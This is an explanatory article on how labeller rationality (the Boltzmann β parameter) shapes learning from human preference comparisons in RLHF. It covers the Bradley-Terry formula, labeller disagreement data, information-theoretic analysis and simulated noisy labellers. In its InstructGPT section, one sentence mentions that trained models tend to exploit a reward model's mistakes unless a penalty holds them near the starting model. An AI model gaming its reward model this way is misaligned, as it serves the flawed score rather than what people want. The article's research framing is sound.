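# How labeller rationality affects learning from human preference data

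## What rationality means when people label preferences

Learning from human preferences trains a machine-learning system by asking people to compare examples of its behaviour. Engineers use it when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, whose individual actions are hard to score. Someone who could never write a scoring rule for the robot can usually still watch two attempts at a task and pick the better one. Researchers mostly call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has been a standard part of training chatbots since about 2022.

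People sometimes pick the worse of two options because they misread, hurry, or find the two so close that their choice is nearly random. Anyone who builds a system to learn from these choices has to assume something about how reliable they are. Most work on the subject expresses that assumption as a single number, the rationality level.

### From comparisons to a trained system

A comparison is a question about which of two options is better, and a labeller is the person or program that answers it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The labeller preferred the other answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source.

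Comparisons of answers to a few tens of thousands of prompts are enough to change how a large language model behaves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continued text but often ignored instructions, into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked alternative outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to fit a reward function, which gives each option a number for how good it is. For language models, the reward function is itself a language model (a "reward model") whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single score.

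The last step needed no labellers. InstructGPT answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted InstructGPT towards the answers that scored well. Engineers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because without one the system tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

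In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. They had no reward function for this, so they watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly do a backflip and land upright.

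Here the three steps ran at the same time. The robot's policy (the program that chooses its actions) kept producing new clips, the labellers kept comparing them, and the learner kept refitting the reward function. When the team instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy sometimes behaved oddly. In the video game Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

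### The Boltzmann formula

Both projects needed a rule that connects rewards, which nobody can observe, with answers, which everybody can. The standard rule starts from the reward gap, the reward of option A minus the reward of option B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

Here β is the rationality level, and a labeller who answers this way is "Boltzmann-rational". When β is 0, the answers are random. As β grows, the labeller makes fewer mistakes, and in the limit makes none. The table gives the chance of a correct answer, meaning the labeller picks the option with the higher reward.

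| β | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 92% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

The formula assumes that people err mostly when the options are close, as reading across a row shows. This is its main empirical assumption, and Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, think it probably explains why the model works as well as it does. But the assumption is doubtful when the gap is large, because a bored labeller will sometimes click the wrong button even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and his co-authors allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct answer at 95% however large the gap.

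The share of wrong answers a labeller gives depends on how far apart the options are as well as on β, so β is not itself an error rate. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, built a program that answers by the Boltzmann formula, treating a trained reward model's scores as the truth. Their settings imply that at β = 1 the program contradicts the reward model on between 20% and 25% of comparisons between summaries, and on nearly 30% of comparisons between chatbot replies. The program is equally rational in both cases, but it errs more often on the replies because their scores on that reward model are closer together.

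The learner uses the same formula to fit a reward function. It starts from a guess, computes how probable each collected answer would be if the guess were true, and adjusts the guess to make the whole collection more probable. The usual penalty for a single answer is minus the logarithm of its probability. If β is 1 and the current guess puts the chosen option's reward 1 above the rejected option's, the answer has a probability of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.31. If the guess puts the chosen option 1 below instead, the probability is 0.27 and the penalty is 1.31, so the answer changes the guess much more. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing.

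Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons, so many papers call it the Bradley-Terry model. Under the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice rule, which covers any number of options, the chance that a person picks an option equals that option's share of the total weight. The Elo rating system used in chess is closely related, and predicts who will win from the difference in players' points.

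The idea of inferring a reward function from behaviour comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. That method starts from demonstrations of a task. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently proposed learning from preferences instead in 2011. The 2017 backflip work then combined that approach with deep neural networks.

In preference labelling, "rational" means only that a labeller's choices are consistent with some reward function, which is much less than it means in ordinary speech. A labeller who always prefers the longer response, whatever it says, is perfectly rational by this definition, because their choices never contradict a reward function based on word count. The same choices may look close to random when scored against a reward function for accuracy. A rationality level is therefore always relative to a particular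 reward function, and a high one is no evidence of good judgement.

### Actual β and assumed β

Learning from preferences involves two rationality levels. The actual β describes how rationally the labeller answers. The assumed β is the value the learner uses to interpret those answers, which may differ from the actual β. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons. A learner that assumes β = 1 will infer a reward gap of 1. If it assumes β = 0.5, it will infer a gap of 2. If it assumes β = 5, it will infer a gap of only 0.2, because such a careful labeller would almost always choose A if A were much better.

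Most training pipelines implicitly fix the assumed value of β at 1. The formulas in Christiano and colleagues and in the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues both omit β, which is the same as setting it to 1. Freedman and colleagues include β explicitly and remark that earlier work typically takes its value as known and treats all the answers as if one person had given them.

If the learner can rescale all the rewards together, the choice of β is mostly a choice of units, because the data determine only the product of β and the reward gap. Doubling every reward and halving β gives exactly the same probabilities. The choice matters when something else fixes the scale of the rewards, such as a penalty of fixed size for straying from the starting model. It also matters when labellers with different levels of rationality contribute to one dataset, since no single reward scale fits them all.

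The symbol β has a different meaning in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its β controls how close the policy stays to its starting point, with larger values keeping it closer. A setting of β = 0.5 in a DPO run therefore gives no information about how reliable the labellers were.

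DPO's β is easy to confuse with the labeller's rationality because it sits in the same place in the formula. DPO treats β × log(new probability / old probability) as the reward of an answer, where the new and old probabilities are those the trained model and the starting model give to that answer. It then applies the logistic function to the difference between two answers' rewards, with the labeller's rationality set to 1. Any other rationality level would multiply DPO's β, so halving either one has the same effect on the loss, and the two can't be separated using the training data.

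Notation varies between papers. Gao and colleagues use β for the DPO parameter and describe the labeller by a "temperature" γ, which is 1 divided by the rationality level. From here on, β means the rationality level unless stated otherwise.

### How often real labellers disagree

A labeller's β can't be observed directly, but we can measure how often labellers disagree. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of chatbot answers. Even after the researchers dropped the person who agreed least with the rest, agreement among the other five was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well, at 0.68 on a similar scale.

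Other recent datasets look much the same:

- In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three labellers chose among four possible labels for each comparison. All three agreed on 39% of the comparisons and all three differed on 8%. That works out to two labellers giving the same label about 57% of the time.
- Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons, each with answers from two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them, counting ties as a separate answer.
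- For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, about as subjective a question as one could ask. Pairs of labellers agreed 56% of the time.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early language-model project, labellers agreed with the researchers on about 73% of comparisons, excluding ties. Freedman and colleagues put the disagreement between labellers and researchers at 23% to 37% across that project and two others, including InstructGPT.

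Those percentages would give noise rates, meaning the share of answers that go against the true reward function, only if the researchers were infallible. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another only 65% to 80% of the time before they discussed the comparisons, and about 95% of the time afterwards. If labeller and researcher are equally error-prone and err independently, 73% agreement means that each is wrong about 16% of the time, rather than that the labeller is wrong 27% of the time. The true figure could be below 16% or above 27% if the two groups share the same mistakes or want different things.

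Asking the same person twice rules out differences in taste between people as a cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people came back after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers to their own questions. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. If their errors were independent, and setting ties aside, this is consistent with people picking the answer they really prefer between 68% and 80% of the time. The figure would be 80% if all the comparisons were equally hard.

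The same data allow a small test of the Boltzmann formula. When a person had first said "much better", the choice stayed the same 74% of the time, against 59% for "slightly better". The formula predicts a difference in this direction, but with 46 comparisons in one group and 29 in the other, it could easily be due to chance. Jha found no such pattern in MultiPref, where experts and crowd workers disagreed about as often when the two models being compared were far apart in quality as when they were close. I wouldn't say this refutes the formula, since a much stronger model can still give an answer that is no better on a particular prompt.

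Some published agreement figures are much higher, usually because the data were cleaned. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report agreement of 0.89 over 40,476 comparisons, on a scale that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. They first collected three to five answers per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, kept the disputed comparisons and found agreement of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset, on the same kind of scale. The datasets differ in other ways, so cleaning may not explain the whole gap, but the 0.89 figure covers only the comparisons that were kept and is a poor guide to how a labeller will answer a new one.

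Not all of the inconsistency is random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared scores out of 100 that the same person gave to identical or very similar material. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which looks like noise. But the less consistent people in PluriHarms also gave lower harm ratings on average, and errors that tend in one direction do not fit the Boltzmann formula.

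Much of the disagreement between people may not be error. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of disputed comparisons by cause and found that over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as an answer's length or difficulty, or an unclear prompt. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample. When one labeller wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, both can be choosing with a very high β under their own reward functions. A learner that assumes a single shared reward function will still treat one of them as mistaken.

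## How much one answer teaches at different rationality levels

A labeller who never makes mistakes is best if the learner only needs to know which of two options is better, but a labeller who sometimes makes mistakes can teach it more about how much better that option is. For now, we assume the learner knows the labeller's β, so the actual and assumed values are the same.

### Learning which option is better

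Say the learner thinks there is a 50% chance that A is better than B by 1, and a 50% chance that B is better than A by 1. Its uncertainty is exactly one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. A labeller with β = 0.5 picks the better option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.622, so after one answer the learner is 62.2% sure of one possibility and gives the other 37.8%. The standard formula for uncertainty then gives

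−0.622 × log₂(0.622) − 0.378 × log₂(0.378) = 0.956 bits

The answer therefore provides 1 − 0.956, or about 0.04 bits of information. With β = 5, the labeller is right with probability 0.993, which leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, so the answer provides about 0.94 bits.

Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen option by exp(β × gap), which equals exp(β) here. This factor is 1.65 for the careless labeller and 148 for the careful one. To match one answer from the careful labeller, the careless one has to choose one option ten more times than the other, which takes about 40 answers on average. On this task, a more rational labeller always provides more information per answer, up to a limit of one bit.

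### Learning how much better it is

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which a less rational labeller teaches more about the size of a preference. Suppose A is slightly better than B. A perfectly rational labeller always picks A, just as they would if A were enormously better, so their answers don't show how large the gap is. A less rational labeller sometimes picks B, from which the learner can infer that the two options are close.

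Suppose the learner already knows that A is better and thinks the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. A labeller with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so each answer is some evidence about which case is true. A labeller with β = 10 picks A over 99% of the time in both cases, so the answers hardly help the learner tell which is true. The table gives the value of one answer, in bits, for both tasks.

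| β | Which option is better? (gap of 1) | Is the gap 0.5 or 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.003 |
| No mistakes | 1 | 0 |

Usually the gap could be any number, so the useful quantity is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the answers depend on the gap. If one answer has Fisher information I, the best estimate of the gap from n answers has a standard error of about 1 / √(n × I).

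Let p be the probability of a correct answer. When the gap grows slightly, the logarithm of p rises at a rate of β(1−p), and the logarithm of the probability of a wrong answer falls at a rate of βp. The Fisher information is the average of the squares of these rates:

p × β²(1−p)² + (1−p) × β²p² = β²p(1−p)

Raising β increases the β² term, because the labeller's choices respond more sharply to the gap, but it shrinks the p(1−p) term, because the answers become more predictable. For a fixed gap, the product is largest when x = β × gap satisfies x × tanh(x/2) = 2, which gives x ≈ 2.4 and p ≈ 0.92, meaning the labeller is right about 92% of the time.

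The best β therefore depends on the gap. It is 24 for a gap of 0.1, 2.4 for a gap of 1, and 0.8 for a gap of 3, so no single value is ideal for a dataset that mixes close calls with easy ones.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) derives the same formula from a psychological model of choice. In this model, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes their choices slower and more consistent, which amounts to a higher β. It also makes those choices more informative about close comparisons and less informative about all others.

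A learner normally has to work out both the order of the options and the size of the gap between them, and the relative importance of the two changes as it learns. Barnett and colleagues calculated the most useful β for a range of starting beliefs about a single weight. The highest β was best when those beliefs favoured neither option or were very uncertain about the size of the gap. A β of around 1 was often better when the beliefs were fairly certain about the order and covered a narrow range of sizes. Barnett and colleagues used these results to build an algorithm that chooses which labeller to ask.

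### When the size matters

A learner that only has to pick the best item from a list needs only the order of the items. When outcomes are uncertain, it also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. An error-free labeller who compares the outcomes ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases, so the learner can never tell from the answers whether the agent should gamble.

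Answers from a labeller with β = 0.25 would eventually show whether the win is worth 9 or 11, because this labeller mistakenly prefers the safe result 9.5% of the time if the win is worth 9 and 6% of the time if it is worth 11. With β = 1, the mistakes are too rare to be useful. They occur in about one in 8,000 answers if the win is worth 9 and one in 60,000 if it is worth 11.

Error-free comparisons also don't show how to trade off one prompt against another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) considers two language models, one that gives better medical advice and one that writes with better style. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on every prompt and still want different models, because they disagree about how much the medical prompt matters. Their error-free comparisons would be identical, so any training method that used only those comparisons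 would give both developers the same model, and one developer would get the wrong model. Training does make such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, the loss ended higher than it started on 27% of them, even though the average loss fell.

The size of the reward gap also matters when the learner weighs reward against a penalty, such as the usual one for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues show that, with this penalty, training should multiply each answer's probability by exp(reward / τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and τ = 1, the better answer should end up 2.7 times as likely as the other when their rewards differ by 1, and 20 times as likely when they differ by 3.

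Trade-offs between features are a partial exception, because an error-free labeller can sometimes reveal the exchange rate between them. Suppose someone choosing restaurants will give up two points of spiciness for one extra point of cleanliness, but not three. A point of cleanliness is then worth between two and three points of spiciness to them, and further questions can narrow the range. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes each error-free choice as ruling out all the feature weights on one side of a plane.

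How much error-free comparisons reveal depends on which options the learner can show. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that in some environments a complete set of these comparisons determines the reward function except for its overall scale. In others, it determines only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. Boltzmann comparisons of the same behaviour also determine the sizes of the rewards, so in this sense the noisy labeller is strictly more informative.

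### Why beliefs converge on the true weights

Barnett and colleagues prove a related result for a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The reward is a weighted sum of an option's features, and the learner starts with a belief about the weights that doesn't rule out the true ones. If it keeps asking Boltzmann-rational labellers random questions, its belief converges on the true weights. The labellers' β values can differ, as long as each is positive and finite.

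The proof compares the true weights with any wrong set. Each answer multiplies the odds between the two by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that answer. Taking logarithms turns the product of these ratios into a sum. The average term in the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when both sets of weights predict the same probabilities. With a positive, finite β, that happens only when they imply the same gap. Otherwise each answer adds evidence for the true weights on average, and the total grows without limit.

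For example, suppose the true gap is 1, a rival set of weights implies a gap of 2, and β = 1. The labeller would pick the better option 73% of the time under the true weights and 88% of the time under the rival weights. An average answer adds 0.083 to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the true weights, so 100 answers typically raise those odds by a factor of nearly 4,000.

At β = 0, every set of weights predicts a 50% chance of each answer, so no answer contributes anything and the learner's belief never changes. At infinite β, the labeller is infallible and the answer depends only on which option is better, so any weights that put the options in the right order predict the same answers as the true weights. Doubling all the weights never changes the order, so the learner can't determine their overall scale from an infallible labeller's answers, however many questions it asks.

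The theorem needs several conditions:

- **The learner knows each β.** Otherwise, as with the reward gap, it learns only the weights multiplied by β. It can still compare sizes if all the answers come from one labeller with a constant β. In the gambling example, it only has to work out whether the win or the loss is further from zero.
- **The labellers really follow the Boltzmann formula.** Skalse and colleagues stress that their own result relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise". Many other kinds of error say nothing about size.
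- **The questions vary enough.** If every pair of restaurants is equally spicy, the learner never finds out how much spiciness matters.

The last condition is easy to break without noticing. Knox and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length. Such comparisons therefore can't show which constant is right, however many are collected. But the constant can change what the agent does in a task that ends when it reaches a goal. If the reward per step changes from −1 to +1, an agent that would have hurried to the goal avoids it instead.

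### Is it worth learning size from mistakes?

Mistakes reveal the size of the gap between two options only when they become rarer as the gap grows. Engineers therefore can't get the same information by adding random errors to good labels. If someone flips 8% of an infallible labeller's answers at random, the error rate is 8% whether the gap is tiny or huge, so it can't be used to estimate the gap.

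Even at the best possible β, one answer gives little information about the size of a gap. The Fisher information per answer is then 0.44 / gap², so estimating one gap with a standard error of 10% takes about 230 answers to the same question. If the gap is 1, it takes about 500 answers at β = 1, 600 at β = 5 and 22,000 at β = 10.

Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets for language models usually have only one answer per comparison. A learner can compensate by pooling comparisons that share features, since they all provide evidence about the same weights, but this still takes a lot of data when answers are noisy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Boltzmann errors changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels. The results still followed the scaling trend from the error-free experiment, though slightly less closely. The paper's theory predicts the trend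 only with a larger number of comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum's deeper objection is that error rates may measure how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. People will almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. A learner using the Boltzmann formula would treat these as similar gaps. People might choose the dangerous advice even less often than the misspelled answer, which would reveal a larger gap, but distinguishing an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01% takes thousands of answers, and a few misclicks would hide the difference.

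In principle, asking labellers how strongly they prefer one option is far more efficient than asking only which one they prefer. If a labeller estimates the gap directly, with random errors of standard deviation s, the Fisher information is 1 / s². This is more than a simple choice from the best possible labeller provides whenever s is less than about 1.5 times the gap. Even a rating that is typically wrong by the size of the gap gives more than twice as much information as that labeller's choice.

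Wilde and colleagues had people answer with a slider, moving it towards the robot movement they preferred, and further for a stronger preference. They prove that, for the same questions, the learner's worst-case error is never larger with error-free slider answers than with error-free choices. In a driving simulation and two studies with people and a real robot, the learner did better with the slider than with choices.

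Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to swap one chatbot answer for another, and collected over 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing an answer. In a small test where two models differed on only three prompts, training on the amounts picked the model the labeller preferred 90% of the time, against 83% for DPO on simple choices. In full training runs, the model trained on the amounts beat GPT-4's answers on 5.9% of prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 3.8% for DPO. It did worse than DPO on comparisons where only style differed, as one would expect if people would pay little for style.

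The efficiency calculation assumes that ratings are unbiased and on a common scale. The inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms suggest that real ratings often aren't. Asking labellers how strongly they prefer one answer to another avoids some of this, because a habit of scoring everything high doesn't affect the comparison. But one labeller may still say "much better" where another would say "slightly better".

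Researchers can also ask labellers about the decision itself. In the gambling example, one error-free answer to "would you take this gamble?" settles whether the win is large enough to justify the risk, which no number of error-free comparisons between outcomes could do. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles determine the total reward of each course of behaviour, up to a change of scale and an added constant. The method only works if people judge gambles by their average reward, and the questions are harder to write for a chatbot than for a game.

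Response times are even easier to collect, and they can indicate the strength of a preference because people usually decide faster when it is strong. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, Li and colleagues found that adding response times helped the learner find the best option more reliably. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compared several signs of strength on the MultiPref chatbot data and found that response times were no use there. This may be because the labellers also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings, which added to the time.

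Asking labellers directly whether their preference was "slight" or "clear" did little better in that experiment. It raised the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The best signal was how many of the four labellers agreed, which raised the score by 3 points. Agreement is close to the quantity in the Boltzmann argument because people disagree more when the gap is small, though they may also disagree because they want different things. With this signal, the learner matched the ordinary method using about 30% fewer comparisons, but each comparison needed four labels.

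## Building simulated labellers with a chosen level of rationality

Most experiments on labeller rationality use simulated labellers instead of people. Researchers choose a reward function to treat as the true one, then write a program that uses it to answer comparison queries with a chosen kind and amount of error.

With a simulated labeller, researchers can easily calculate which answers are wrong and how much reward the finished system has lost by learning from them, neither of which they can know for certain with human labellers. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) divide the true reward an agent earns after learning from comparisons by the true reward it earns when trained directly on the true reward function. A score of 1 means that the agent earned as much reward either way.

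Simulation also lets researchers change β while keeping everything else fixed. A program can answer the same comparisons at β = 2 and again at β = 1, which a person cannot do on request.

Simulated labels are also cheap. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ran 12,000 experimental set-ups, many of them with 40,000 labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 labels. At that rate, one set of 40,000 human labels would have cost around $12,000.

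### The B-Pref labeller

The B-Pref program compares two clips of equal length, either 25 or 50 time steps, and the true reward function gives every step a reward. The program goes through four steps in order:

1. **Skip.** It adds up the reward in each clip. If even the better total is below a threshold, it discards the comparison, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth judging.
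2. **Tie.** If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, it calls the clips equally good. The learner treats this as half a vote for each.
3. **Choose.** Otherwise it picks a clip using the Boltzmann formula, but with totals that can give later steps more weight. With a discount of 0.9, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step after it.
4. **Flip.** With a fixed probability, it reverses its choice.

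The discount simulates a labeller who mostly remembers how a clip ended. With a discount factor of 0.9, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight, and the first step carries less than 1% as much weight as the last.

Discounting also shrinks the reward gap. If one clip is better by the same amount at all 50 steps, a discount of 0.9 cuts the gap to a fifth, which has the same effect on the labeller's choice as dividing β by five. A labeller with a discount and a finite β therefore chooses more randomly than one with the same β and no discount.

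If each answer has a 10% chance of being flipped, accuracy can't exceed 90%, however large the gap. When β × gap is 3, the Boltzmann step is right 95% of the time, and the flips reduce that to 86%. Christiano and his co-authors assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which is a milder error because half of the random answers are right by luck.

Lee and colleagues define six standard labellers, each of which differs from the error-free one in a single setting:

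| Labeller | β | Discount | Flip probability | Skip threshold | Tie threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | 10% of average | 0 |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% of average |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Stoc and Mistake make random errors, and the learners that Lee and colleagues tested often did badly with both. Skip and Equal sometimes decline to choose, but never pick the worse clip. Myopic is perfectly consistent, but it follows a reward function that overweights the end of the clip, so its errors are systematic.

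The "average" in the table is the mean reward that the robot's current policy earns over the length of a clip. If the policy earns 0.5 per step, a 50-step clip is worth 25 on average and the threshold is 2.5. The threshold rises as the robot improves. This rule only works when rewards are positive, because a negative average makes the threshold negative and the labeller then never declares a tie.

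Lee and colleagues scaled the thresholds this way because rewards are much larger in some tasks than in others. They did not scale β, which is 1 for Stoc in every task. Stoc is therefore more accurate on tasks with larger reward gaps, so its results on different tasks don't correspond to a single level of reliability.

Researchers still use these labellers, often with changes. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains simulated robots for up to 100 simulated users who want different behaviour, such as different speeds. Its noisy labeller makes all five kinds of error at once, with β = 12, a discount of 0.9, a 10% chance of flipping the label, and skip and tie thresholds at 10% of the average clip's reward. It applies the discount before the skip and tie checks, whereas B-Pref uses undiscounted total rewards for both.

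*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five B-Pref errors to a format in which users judge one clip at a time as positive or negative. Each clip's score is compared with a fixed threshold instead of a second clip's score.

### Three kinds of error for language models

Text doesn't come with a reward function, as robot simulators do, so researchers train a reward model on human preferences, called a gold reward model. They treat its scores as correct within the experiment, even though the scores will not match what people want in some cases.

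Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model for each of their two tasks, summarisation and dialogue. They dropped B-Pref's discounting because people don't usually judge a text by its last part. They also dropped skips and ties, on the grounds that labellers of text usually have to choose. That is a simplification, since people who label chatbot answers for datasets such as MultiPref can and often do declare a tie. The remaining errors come from three labellers:

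- **Random** gives the gold model's preference, but reverses a fixed percentage of answers.
- **Stochastic** is the Boltzmann-rational labeller, with a temperature (1/β) as its setting.
- **Gaussian** adds a normally distributed error to each answer's gold reward, then always picks the answer with the higher result. It represents a reward model that only approximates the gold one.

A program simulating the Gaussian labeller can either draw one error per answer and keep it, or draw new errors for every comparison. If it keeps the errors, the labeller follows a slightly wrong reward function and always gives the same reply to a repeated question. New errors average out when the question is repeated. The choice made no difference for Gao and colleagues because they put each answer in only one pair, but it would matter if a learner compared the same answer with several others.

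Random flips differ from the other two kinds of error because they affect easy and hard comparisons equally often. Suppose a labeller's only fault is a 10% chance of a flip, and that A is better than B, which is better than C. The labeller prefers A to B 90% of the time, or with odds of 9 to 1, and prefers B to C with the same odds. Under the Boltzmann formula these odds multiply, so the labeller should prefer A to C with odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. But the labeller prefers A to C only 90% of the time, so no set of rewards fits all three figures. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which trains robots with both kinds of labeller, describes flips as producing labels that "no reward function can explain".

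The two labellers also differ in how much reward their mistakes lose. On equal numbers of comparisons with reward gaps of 0.5, 1 and 3, a Boltzmann labeller with β = 1 gets 23% wrong. More than half of these mistakes are at the smallest gap, and only 7% are at the largest. A labeller that flips 23% of its answers makes a third of its mistakes at each gap, so its mistakes lose 1.7 times as much reward.

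Flipped labels on easy comparisons also affect the learner more. If the learner assumes β = 1 and has correctly estimated a gap of 3, a flipped label gives a log loss of 3.05, compared with 0.97 for a gap of 0.5.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a labeller that errs only on close comparisons and has an exact noise rate. For a rate of 20%, it ranks the comparisons by the reward gap the learner currently predicts and flips the labels of the closest 20%. This is harsher than Boltzmann noise in one respect, because a Boltzmann labeller is still right at least half the time on close comparisons, whereas this one is always wrong on those it flips. Which comparisons it flips also depends on the learner's changing predictions, so the errors can't be worked out from the true reward function alone.

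*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares uniform label flips with flips that become more likely as the difference narrows. A temperature controls how quickly the probability rises. Unusually, each label records which of two preferences is stronger.

### Calibrating β to a noise rate

A labeller's accuracy depends on the reward gaps as well as on β. Sun, Shen and Ton show that when the gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the error rate depends only on β multiplied by the standard deviation of the gaps. The labeller gets 32.5% of comparisons wrong when this product is 1, 22% when it is 2, and 16% when it is 3.2.

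For this reason, researchers often choose a noise rate first and then search for the β that produces it. A simple method has three steps:

1. Score both options in a sample of comparisons with the true reward function.
2. For a trial value of β, calculate the chance of a wrong answer to each comparison, which is 1 / (1 + exp(β × size of gap)), and average the results.
3. Raise β if the average is above the target, lower it if the average is below, and repeat.

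For the equal mix of gaps of 0.5, 1 and 3, β = 1 gives a noise rate of 23%, and raising β to 1.23 lowers it to 20%.

Gao and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples for each task and raised the temperature in steps of 0.01 until they reached the target noise rate. A 20% noise rate required a temperature of 0.9 for summaries and 0.53 for dialogue, or a β of about 1.1 and 1.9. The dialogue labeller needs a β 1.7 times as high for the same noise rate because the gold scores of dialogue replies are closer together than those of summaries.

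Equal changes in β don't produce equal changes in noise. For summaries, reducing noise from 40% to 20% required raising β more than fourfold, from 0.26 to 1.1. Reducing it from 20% to 10% required slightly more than doubling β, to 2.5.

The table shows how often the three labellers err on summaries when each is set to an overall noise rate of 20%.

| Gap in gold reward | Random | Stochastic (β = 1.1) | Gaussian |
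|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 36% | 37% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.4% | 0.06% |

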